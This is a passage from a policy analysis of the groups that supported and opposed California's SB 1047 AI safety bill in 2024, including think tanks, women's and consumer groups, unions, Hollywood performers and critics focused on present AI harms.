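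- A university fine-tunes an existing covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, for $3 million. Under the June amendments, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, the university would have become the developer of a covered model. Mozilla's worry was justified here.

The August amendments fixed the second case by adding the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the Frontier Model Division. Mozilla had worried about the division's power over the threshold, but another state agency took over that power.

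The disagreement over who was responsible for modified models remained. If someone spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model, the duties stayed with the company that had built the original. This protected small developers, but it gave a large company such as Meta less reason to release a model that it could no longer control. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, had raised concerns in May and still objected to the burden on open-source development when the bill was on Newsom's desk.

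### The free-market nonprofits

In June, every registered opponent was a business or trade body, but the later veto campaign also included think tanks. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) reproduces a letter that eight organizations signed on August 27, the day before the Assembly vote. Two of them, R Street and TechFreedom, are nonprofit think tanks that generally favor light regulation. Engine, a third nonprofit, lobbies for startups.

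The groups that signed a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill wrote that they came "from across the ideological spectrum." One signer, the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, called them "tech and business organizations" and their appeal a "tech industry letter" in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The second description is more accurate, because most of the signers represent companies. They were Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

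In the copy published by NetChoice (2024), the letter's signers mainly argued that SB 1047 regulated the development of models when it should have punished people who misused them. Punishing misuse works well for fraud or harassment, where a court can identify the offender and compensate the victim. It works less well for an engineered pandemic, because the killer may be dead or unknown, and no punishment would undo the harm. SB 1047's supporters wanted rules for developers because prevention matters most in such cases.

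The signers also called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical," and noted that nobody had used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties. That was true, and the bill's sponsors also said that existing models did not pose these risks. The letter cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. But this doesn't show that the harms were only theoretical, because a model doesn't need to learn independently to help a person build a weapon.

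The signers also raised a more technical objection to the $100 million threshold, which depended on the average market price of cloud computing. They thought large customers' privately negotiated discounts would make the average nearly impossible to calculate and let regulators interpret it as they liked. They had a point about the discounts, but the Assembly's June text left the calculation to the developer's reasonable assessment, which reduced the risk of arbitrary state decisions.

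EFF and the free-market groups both thought SB 1047 was too concerned with hypothetical disasters. EFF wanted lawmakers to regulate the harms AI was already causing instead, while the free-market groups warned in their veto letter that California would follow Europe into stagnation if it regulated technology the same way. Both saw value in CalCompute, though only the free-market groups complained that it had shrunk to "a mere feasibility study."

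On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its coalition asked for a veto, objecting in part to the same customer records that worried EFF. They called the rules intrusive and "industry-killing." EFF had warned mainly about how the government might use the information.

### How women's, parents' and consumer groups made the connection

The National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest feminist membership group in the United States, entered the debate after the Legislature passed the bill. So did Fund Her, which helps elect women to office. Both sent Newsom letters urging him to sign it, as did the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). In September, NOW also joined Wiener, youth groups and doctors at an online press conference, according to *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs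 AI bills to rein in election misinformation*, a news story on NOW's website.

The National Organization for Women (NOW) emphasized California's influence in its letter. A line quoted on its *Tag* page for AI (2024) predicted that the state's safety standards "will change the world." After the veto, NOW's president, Christian F. Nunes, argued in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* that unregulated AI would have devastating consequences, which would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. Nunes also recalled that Congress had failed to regulate social media early, and that people had then used it as "a weapon of hate" against women, people of color and LGBTQIA+ people.

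The claim about unequal effects fits the disasters that SB 1047 covered. A long blackout, for example, is most dangerous for people who depend on medical equipment at home or can't afford to go elsewhere. A group that represents such people has a reason to care about attacks on the power grid, even when those people aren't the target.

But Nunes also mentioned online hate and the manipulation of consumers, which the bill did not cover. SB 1047 would not have stopped a company from releasing a model that made it easier to harass women, unless the model also posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Nunes's case for the bill therefore depended partly on the chance that making AI companies legally responsible for one kind of harm would lead California to do the same for others.

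Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group that campaigns on privacy and corporate conduct, also compared AI with social media. *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature*, which the group published in July, asked readers to imagine that Facebook had been required twenty years earlier to show that its products were safe. It blamed the lack of such a law for disrupted elections and widespread damage to mental health. The group also said that AI companies had already promised most of what the bill required and that SB 1047 was "calling their bluff," an argument the sponsors had also made.

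Wiener had made the same comparison at the June hearing. When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting, he answered that lawmakers had waited on data privacy and social media and had acted only after the damage was done.

Social media is good evidence for regulating a technology before its makers become too powerful to challenge, but it is weaker evidence for SB 1047 in particular. A law modeled on SB 1047 would probably have missed most of what Consumer Watchdog criticized Facebook for. Facebook was a tiny company twenty years before the bill, so a law that covered only the most expensive products would have exempted it. Disrupted elections and damaged mental health would not have counted as critical harm either, at least in most cases.

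Consumer Watchdog continued to support SB 1047 after the August amendments because it thought the basic framework had survived and the whistleblower protections were important. But it wrote in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill had come out with "a little less teeth" and still let companies report on their own safety practices. EFF had also objected to the self-reporting.

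Consumer Watchdog also kept working on present harms while it followed SB 1047. The same two articles covered bills on discriminatory algorithms, children's data and self-driving vehicles. The group criticized the algorithm bill more sharply than SB 1047, and reported that the algorithm bill seemed to have been drafted with help from Workday, a company that sells hiring software.

ParentsTogether Action, a national parents' group, wrote to Newsom on September 17 that parents were always "playing catch up" with new dangers to their children, from social media to gun violence, while the people behind those dangers gained money and power (ParentsTogether Action, 2024). Like NOW, it began with a general lesson about acting early and applied it to AI. Parents could accept that lesson without a view on how likely an AI-made virus was, which helps explain why the bill appealed to people beyond those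 who studied catastrophic risk.

The sponsors publicized this wider support. The Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces part of their statement after the veto, which named NOW, ParentsTogether and the Latino Community Foundation among the bill's supporters. The statement also reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition from Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. These numbers are small for a state of about 39 million people. They count people the campaign reached and persuaded, so they are better evidence of an organized campaign than of what Californians in general thought.

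The Latino Community Foundation supported the bill from June until the veto, through the largest amendments. Indivisible had registered its support in April. Their names alone don't show why they supported it. They may have worried about disasters, distrusted the companies, liked CalCompute or trusted the sponsors who asked them to join.

### The groups that stayed off the lists

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP and the AI Now Institute are on neither the April nor the June list. AI Now, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, had criticized AI's effects on workers and minorities for years. All three groups had an interest in AI policy, so both sides of the SB 1047 debate could have benefited from their support.

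Their absence from the lists doesn't show where they stood, because the lists cover only two hearings and a group could have written to lawmakers later, as NOW did. Groups also had other bills to work on. EFF alone followed nearly 100 California bills in 2024, and it worked with dozens of organizations to defeat the facial recognition bill. For a group whose members faced false arrests or biased hiring software that year, a bill about models that did not exist yet could easily have been a lower priority.

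## Why did unions and Hollywood performers support it?

Several unions supported SB 1047 even though it had no rules on layoffs, wages or digital copies of performers. They included the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers. More than 125 entertainers also wrote to Governor Newsom in support of the bill in the last week before his deadline. The performers mostly said that they distrusted the large technology companies and believed the AI insiders who warned of disasters. The other unions said much less about their reasons.

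The bill protected people who worked for AI developers and reported dangers. It also made labor organizations eligible to help plan CalCompute, but few ironworkers or actors stood to gain from either provision.

### Which unions took a position

The table below combines the two committee lists, the September letters and a list of supporting unions that the bill's sponsors published on the day of the veto. The union list is from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). A dash means that no reason appears in the committee papers, hearing records or press reports.

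| Organization | Evidence of its position in 2024 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ironworkers' district council | April 2 Senate list; sponsors' list, September 29 | — |
| SEIU California | June 18 Assembly list; July 2 hearing; sponsors' list | — |
| SAG-AFTRA | Letter to Newsom, made public September 11; sponsors' list | AI had already hurt its members, and lawmakers should protect them and the public |
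| An association of voice actors | Joint letter to Newsom, September 19 | The industry had failed to regulate itself |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Sponsors' list | — |
| United Food and Commercial Workers | Sponsors' list | — |
| Teamsters | None | — |
| California Nurses Association | None | — |

The ironworkers were the first union to support the bill. They are missing from the June list, but the sponsors still counted them as supporters in September, so they probably just did not file a second letter.

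SEIU California was the only union on the California State Assembly privacy committee's June list of supporters. Its lobbyist, Terry Brennand, also attended the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on July 2. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he said only that SEIU was "in support," because the rules allowed only the main witnesses to say more. SEIU may have explained its support in a letter, but the privacy committee's June analysis quoted only two of the sponsors and a coalition of labs and startups.

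The California Federation of Labor Unions is the state's umbrella body for unions, so its support mattered more than a single local union's. The sponsors did not say when or why it joined them.

The positions of the Teamsters and the nurses are less clear. Neither union is on the April or June list, and the sponsors did not name them after the veto. The sponsors listed only some supporters, but both unions are large and well known in Sacramento, and a campaign trying to show broad support would probably have mentioned them. They may have taken no position.

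Both unions later supported legislation on AI in the workplace. The nurses signed a joint letter for a bill in 2025, and in 2026 a Teamsters representative testified alongside one from the Labor Federation for a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. According to CalMatters' transcript, McNerney told the hearing that workers deserved to have a real person make the final call about their jobs, a kind of protection SB 1047 did not offer.

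### The bills that did protect performers

SAG-AFTRA had two other AI bills before the Legislature in 2024, and both dealt directly with its members' work. They grew out of the 118-day actors' strike of 2023. AI was a main sticking point in the negotiations, according to KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024). Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios had to get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of the performer's voice or likeness) and pay for it.

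SAG-AFTRA described the two bills this way:

- AB 2602 barred contract terms that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done, unless the contract described the intended uses reasonably specifically and a lawyer or union had represented the performer.
- AB 1836 barred the use of a dead performer's voice or likeness in a digital replica without the estate's consent. It also removed exemptions for film and television from the existing law.

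Suppose an actor with no lawyer or union signs a contract that lets a studio scan her face and use the scan "for any purpose." The studio then puts the digital copy in a sequel instead of hiring her. AB 2602 would stop the studio from relying on that clause. SB 1047 would not help her, even if a very large AI model made the copy, because a lost acting job is not a "critical harm" under the bill.

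SAG-AFTRA put far more work into AB 2602 and AB 1836 than into SB 1047. Screen Daily reported that it sponsored both. One of its vice presidents, Jodi Long, testified for AB 1836 in the Senate, and its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, lobbied the governor's office. When AB 2602 passed the Senate 37–1, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called it "one of our top legislative priorities" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). Neither committee list for SB 1047 includes the union, and its letter became public only after the bill had passed.

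Newsom signed both replica bills on September 17 at the union's Los Angeles headquarters. Its president, Fran Drescher, thanked him and said that AI threatened workers "in all fields" and that nobody should introduce a technology without considering "its long-term impact on humanity and the natural world."

Wiener also distinguished SB 1047 from other bills, telling the July hearing that those dealt with problems such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and algorithmic discrimination.

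### What SAG-AFTRA and the voice actors wrote

SAG-AFTRA asked its members on September 10 to speak up for SB 1047, and The Verge published the union's letter to Newsom the next day. After accurately summarizing the bill's safety rules, the union wrote that it knew "all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" because people had made pornographic deepfakes of its members and stolen their likenesses. It called SB 1047 "a measured first step" toward protecting members and the public.

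This argument has a gap, since SB 1047 would not have stopped the deepfakes or the theft. The letter makes more sense as an argument from experience. Performers had seen companies release AI tools and leave other people to deal with the damage, and they expected the same companies to be no more careful with more dangerous models. The National Organization for Women argued similarly from its experience with social media.

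In a September 19 letter, the president of the voice actors' association and a fellow at an AI policy nonprofit asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013. AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Voice actors had an interest in that disclosure because developers can train synthetic voices on recordings of real ones.

The letter gave no comparable reason for SB 1047. It treated both bills as part of one effort to make AI companies open and accountable, and said that Americans' trust in AI had fallen from 50 to 35 percent. It also presented the bills as compromises that public and civil society groups had already negotiated. It asked Newsom to reject the idea that the state had to choose between regulation and innovation.

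On September 24, SAG-AFTRA also joined a separate letter supporting AB 2013, according to the Transparency Coalition (2024), a group that campaigns for disclosure of training data. Newsom signed AB 2013 but not SB 1047.

### The artists' letter

Also on September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. Signers named in the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) included the director Ava DuVernay, the producer Shonda Rhimes, the songwriter Diane Warren and the actors Pedro Pascal and Mark Ruffalo. By the day of the veto, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists in support.

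Many of the union's leaders signed too, including Drescher, Crabtree-Ireland, Fisher and 12 members of the national board (Lovely, 2024, *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, The Verge).

The signers thanked Newsom for the two replica bills but said that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." They wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore." As evidence, they cited a statement that people inside the industry had made two weeks earlier. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had backed the bill. The employees believed that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to get biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

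Artists could reasonably rely on people who knew the technology better than they did, but experts disagreed about the bill. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, two of the field's best-known researchers, opposed it. The artists wrote that "billionaire opponents" dismissed the dangers as fantastical, a description that fit LeCun and Li poorly.

It is not clear who organized the letter. A person in contact with the celebrities told Lovely that one of the signers had written it, but Lovely did not name the writer. The bill's sponsors were recruiting public figures at about the same time. Their campaign page *Help spread the word!* asked creators and influencers to record short videos for Newsom, and offered talking points, draft scripts and feedback. After the veto, the sponsors offered reporters interviews with Fisher, Ruffalo and three members of the union's board, through a contact at the Center for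 AI Safety. So an artist may well have written the letter, but the artists were not working separately from the sponsors.

The signers had some influence with Newsom. Several had supported him against the 2021 recall, and J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. "We voted for you," they wrote, and said they wanted to keep believing that Newsom would stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants." A personal appeal might work, since Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times the week before that a bill like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was."

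Some of the celebrities already suspected they would lose. Lovely's source said they felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with heavy publicity so that people would think he had dealt with AI and not notice when he vetoed "the big one." Others still expected him to sign SB 1047.

### What best explains their support

The 2023 strike explains why performers were paying attention. Jason George, an actor and SAG-AFTRA board member who had been on its negotiating team, called the members "canaries in the coal mine." He said they had become acutely aware of how much AI would change, and thought this was why they were so vocal. But the strike led most directly to bills about performers' own work. SAG-AFTRA was following 18 other state and federal AI bills in 2024, mostly about subjects like replicas, deepfakes and copyright. Lovely reported that SB 1047 was the first AI bill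 outside its own industry that the union had backed. The strike also doesn't explain why the ironworkers and SEIU supported the bill months earlier.

The dates suggest that SAG-AFTRA did not join Wiener's coalition to win votes or goodwill for the replica bills. Its letter became public after the Legislature had passed both bills, and its leaders signed the artists' letter a week after Newsom had signed the bills into law. If anything, the leaders risked losing goodwill by pressing Newsom to sign a bill he seemed to dislike while AB 2013 was still on his desk.

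Whistleblower protection seems a natural reason for unions to support the bill, since it protects employees from their employers, and it did matter to some people at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety procedures, gave it as one reason for his support in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Existing California law mainly protected workers who reported illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried Kokotajlo were legal.

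But Wiener agreed to expand these protections on July 2, after the ironworkers and SEIU had already registered their support. The Verge's account of SAG-AFTRA's letter doesn't mention them, and the voice actors didn't either. The protections may have made the bill more appealing to unions, but there is little sign that they persuaded any union to back it.

There is even less evidence that unions supported SB 1047 out of loyalty to Wiener. At the same July 2 hearing, just before SB 1047 came up, Wiener presented a bill to regulate the companies that manage prescription drug benefits. A representative of the state's electrical workers and a regional council of sheet metal workers spoke against it. SEIU may still have had a good relationship with Wiener, but unions didn't back a bill just because he had written it.

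Almost all of the supporters' statements express distrust of the technology companies. Adam McKay, a director who signed the artists' letter, said Newsom should show that he "won't cave to Big Tech." Fisher said that putting guardrails on Big Tech wouldn't stifle innovation, and the voice actors said the industry couldn't regulate itself. Distrust alone seems to have been enough for the comedian Adam Conover to support the bill. In a video supporting it, he called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing," but said the billionaires who ran the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them.

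Many performers also seem to have been sincerely worried about catastrophe. Their letters alone can't establish this, because anyone supporting a bill about disasters will mention disasters, and some of the videos may have followed the sponsors' scripts. Performers' independent actions are better evidence. Sean Astin, who became president of SAG-AFTRA the following year, sent Newsom a detailed letter of his own, arguing that the state still needed SB 1047 because no other bill tried to regulate the largest language models and the computing clusters of the giant companies. That fairly described how it differed from the replica bills. George compared Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb.

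After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt still argued in the TIME article *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* that AI safety "isn't science fiction," though they acknowledged that film villains like the Terminator are fantasy.

These two motives fit together, because a performer who thinks companies will cut corners has more reason to believe an employee who says the next model could be dangerous. The two explain more of the support from SAG-AFTRA's leaders and the artists who spoke publicly than self-interest does.

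The other unions' motives are harder to determine. Distrust of the companies is a reasonable guess for the Labor Federation. The California State Senate's *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence* describes a later news conference where the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, attacked "Big Tech billionaires that are trying to buy our government." But Gonzalez was campaigning for protection from AI at work, not for rules on catastrophic risk. SEIU may have had a more practical reason. Many of its members work in hospitals and nursing homes and would be among the first to deal with an engineered virus or a cyberattack that shut down a hospital's computers.

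## What did critics focused on present harms object to?

Some researchers and advocates objected that SB 1047 dealt with disasters AI might cause one day, while police and employers were already using AI in ways that hurt people. Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), made this criticism most directly. At its strongest, the objection makes four claims:

- The bill covered the wrong harms. It dealt with weapons and cyberattacks and left out discrimination, surveillance and lost work.
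- Its size threshold missed the systems that were already hurting people, which are mostly much smaller and cheaper than a frontier model.
- It treated the companies that build AI as the authorities on what makes AI dangerous.
- It took attention that lawmakers could have given to present harms.

The first two claims describe the bill accurately, so the dispute is about whether they count against it. The other two are harder to judge. Few critics made all four claims about SB 1047, and some politicians and lobbyists used similar language to oppose the bill for other reasons.

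### The 2023 pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The objection predated the bill. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later supported SB 1047, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

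The four researchers rejected the letter. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that AI's harms are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring "active harms right now" a privilege.

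This reply applies only partly to SB 1047. Like the pause letter, the bill prioritized dangers from future models, but it would not have imposed a pause. It would have required companies to publish safety protocols and answer to the Attorney General. These requirements resemble the transparency and accountability that the four researchers wanted, though for different harms.

Their 2023 reply therefore doesn't show what they thought of SB 1047. Public statements on the bill are hard to find from Gebru, Bender, the AI Now Institute, or Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whose phishing example EFF borrowed. Other people cited some of them against the bill. In August 2024, two California Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote that testimony by Bender "directly contradicted" many of the bill's assumptions. But Bender had testified in October 2023, almost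 four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

Narayanan later reviewed a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote after the veto, but that is not a position on the bill either. Bender has continued to reject talk of existential risk. She and Hanna criticized a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on the subject in their May 2026 podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. Of these researchers, only Hanna seems to have criticized SB 1047 itself.

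### What Hanna thought the bill left out

Gebru founded DAIR after Google dismissed her. *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, in Communications of the ACM, describes DAIR as a nonprofit that exposes potential AI harms and supports other approaches to the technology. Hanna had also worked at Google.

After the Legislature passed SB 1047, Hanna told CalMatters (2024) that lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination. She also wanted government standards for potentially discriminatory technology that contractors adopt. She said that SB 1047 had attracted the most noise "for God knows what reason" and that California was not trying to match Europe's rules.

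Suppose police run an image from a store camera through a facial recognition program. The program picks out the wrong man, officers arrest him, and he loses his job while in jail. SB 1047 would not have helped him, for the same reasons it did not cover a biased hiring program. The software almost certainly cost too little to train, and a wrongful arrest is not a "critical harm." A lower size threshold would have solved only the first problem.

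Other critics of the threshold worried instead that the bill could have missed cheaper models as capable as the ones it covered. R Street's coalition made this argument, as does *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note. The note cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. An early version of SB 1047 had covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold, but that clause was gone by the summer of 2024. Restoring it would have helped with this problem but would not have brought the facial recognition program under the bill.

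The bill's whistleblower protections extended to smaller models, but only for warnings about critical harm, so they would not have covered an engineer who reported a biased hiring program. Gebru had raised concerns at Google about harm to underprivileged communities, and the bill would not have protected most warnings of that kind.

### Wildfires and floods

SB 1047's supporters mostly agreed that it left these harms out but did not see this as a flaw. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig compared the objection to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. In his 2024 article for The Nation, *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, he agreed that California and Congress should deal with the other risks too.

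Wiener had already made a similar argument to Zoe Lofgren, one of the bill's critics in Congress. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) explained that Congress often combines related proposals into one large package, while California's Legislature usually considers them one by one. Lawmakers had started the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration. He listed nine of them, which he said he supported, to show that the state was not ignoring present harms.

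The nine bills on that list addressed some critics' concerns better than others. Eight dealt with synthetic content, such as sexual deepfakes, misleading election material and digital replicas of dead performers. None would have restricted police use of facial recognition. Only AB 2930, the bill closest to Hanna's concerns, was mainly about discrimination. Its author withdrew it a few weeks later, after a Senate committee had narrowed it, while SB 1047 passed the legislature.

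Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's office in San Francisco, also saw the bills as complementary. He had advised the lawmakers who wrote SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 3211, a bill on labeling AI-generated content. He told CalMatters in the spring that the three together would do most of what the EU's AI Act was meant to do. AB 3211 failed too, so only SB 1047 reached the governor.

This was a good reason to be disappointed with the Legislature, but it was a reason to oppose SB 1047 only if that bill had made the others less likely to pass or had kept lawmakers from doing more about discrimination.

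### Was the bill about extinction?

Hanna and Lofgren associated SB 1047 with existential risk. Supporters replied that the bill dealt with disasters far smaller than extinction, including cyberattacks that kill nobody. Wiener and two of the sponsors' leaders, Teri Olle and Sneha Revanur, told the journalist Garrison Lovely that they were much more concerned about catastrophes of this kind (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*).

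They were right about the bill's text, but critics understandably made the connection. The Center for AI Safety had quoted its extinction statement when it asked the Senate to pass the bill. Staff for the California State Assembly privacy committee praised the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction."

The reply also doesn't address part of Hanna's point. A power failure is less extreme than extinction, but it was still a prediction. In 2024, nobody had used AI to cause a disaster on the scale the bill described, whereas facial recognition had already harmed people.

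Wiener's best answer was that the danger was near. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill addressed and that large AI models could make it easier for them. In his letter to Lofgren, he cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to soon be able to create novel pathogens. Encode Justice's reply to House Democrats, *Setting the Record Straight*, repeated the comparison with social media that other supporters had made.

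This shows that lawmakers could take the danger of biological weapons seriously without believing in a robot uprising or denying the danger of biased policing. It doesn't prove that they should have put biological weapons first.

### Who gets to define danger?

As part of his case that the risks were real, Wiener told Lofgren that developers of the most advanced models acknowledged them, and he cited documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lessig pointed out that even companies opposing the bill said their models might become dangerous. This could frustrate people who had spent years documenting how AI systems hurt minorities, because a company's prediction about its next product seemed to count for more than their evidence about products already in use.

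Digital-justice and human-rights experts had made this complaint before SB 1047 existed, in a letter published by Free Press. They objected to the attention given to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and wrote that "narrow perceptions of risk" were setting the terms of the debate (*Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*). They said people treated their concerns as negligible because the experts discussed "real and present danger and not science fiction."

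Parts of SB 1047 fit this criticism. Developers would have tested their own models, and the Board of Frontier Models would have had seats reserved for the AI industry but none for civil rights groups. Lofgren and Eshoo added that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulators to protect their own power.

The companies' tests were also open to doubt. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out that OpenAI's internal testing of GPT-4 missed many capabilities that emerged after its release. It also notes that before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which affected 87 million people, Facebook had assured regulators that it protected users' privacy.

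But the bill would also have taken some authority away from developers, by requiring outside audits and allowing the Attorney General to sue. Companies may exaggerate the power of their products to impress investors, but that gives them little reason to want legal liability for what the products do. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill.

### Three versions of the complaint about attention

Critics who said SB 1047 drew attention away from present harms meant different things. Hanna was talking about lawmakers' priorities during the 2024 session. EFF argued more generally that focusing on long-term catastrophes distracts people from what AI is already doing.

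In *California SB 1047* (2024), Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, the founders of the Transparency Coalition, worried that if the bill passed, lawmakers might ignore AI in later sessions because they believed that SB 1047 "took care of all that." Eleveld and Jaisimha wanted rules about training data, which they linked to misinformation and privacy violations. The bill had never covered training data, but they had admired its original purpose and still hoped that later laws could build on it.

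They also thought the August amendments had ruined the bill's enforcement. They compared the bill to a law that punished an oil company for careless drilling only after a spill. The comparison was too harsh, since the Attorney General could still have sought penalties for an imminent threat and court orders for other violations. But if they were right that the bill had become weak, complacency was a greater danger.

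Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, attributed the failure of the discrimination bill to "the power of tech capital" rather than to SB 1047. She wanted lawmakers to declare more uses of AI unacceptable, including using it to evaluate people at work. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, a Jacobin article published after the veto, Lovely acknowledged trade-offs between work on immediate harms and work on existential risks, but disputed that people have to choose one or the other.

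### Samantha Gordon's middle position

Samantha Gordon, chief program officer at the advocacy group TechEquity, agreed with much of Hanna's criticism of the Legislature but still welcomed SB 1047. TechEquity had lobbied for AB 2930, and Gordon told CalMatters that the bill's failure was one reason California's AI rules still had "gaping holes." She had helped organize a working group on AI with privacy, labor and human rights groups. She wanted laws on discrimination, disclosure and transparency, and she wanted lawmakers to consider banning uses of AI that had already hurt people.

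Gordon nevertheless called the passage of Wiener's bill important progress. She said the same of SB 892, which set standards for state agencies' AI service contracts. SB 892 was close to one of Hanna's requests, since the state could use its buying power to influence what contractors offered.

This is consistent, because SB 1047 could be useful against catastrophes and still leave other problems unsolved. Gordon's position also shows that people could believe the state was neglecting discrimination without blaming this bill. Accountable Tech, which had run a petition for the bill, was more forceful. Its director, Nicole Gill, called the veto a "massive giveaway to Big Tech" in its *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024).

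### Lofgren's letter

Lofgren represented much of Silicon Valley and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, she wrote that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs.

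Lofgren listed a broader range of present harms than Hanna did in her interview, but she did not ask Wiener to add protections against any of them. Most of her letter was about other problems. She thought that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements, that companies would stop releasing open models, and that some might leave California. She liked CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but wanted the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

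Lofgren and Eshoo explained their alternative more fully in an August 19 letter to the speaker of the Assembly. They wanted a more targeted approach to demonstrated misuse, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. To prevent biological or chemical attacks, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. After the veto, Lofgren said the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

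Lovely reported that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capitalists, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. These ties are a reason to examine her arguments carefully, but they do not show that the arguments were insincere or wrong. Her letters are better evidence of how she differed from Hanna. She complained that the bill neglected present harms, but fixing that would not have met her objections about open models, immature science and federal authority.

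### How industry used the argument

The Chamber of Progress had criticized SB 1047 in similar terms five months before Lofgren did. In *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), a March letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the group said it supported regulating "specific harms." It said the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. It thought lawmakers should deal with problematic users or applications of AI instead of the companies that develop frontier models.

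The group and its allies took the same position in their August veto letter, which asked lawmakers to target misuse. The 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement had taken nearly the opposite position, that the companies that build these systems should be accountable for them, according to the passages Axbom (2023) quoted. Both sides preferred to talk about actual harms but disagreed about who should answer for them.

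On its campaign page against the bill, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Chamber of Progress mentioned discrimination only to say that the bill discriminated against AI startups. The rest of the page was mostly about innovation, vague requirements and the threat of perjury charges.

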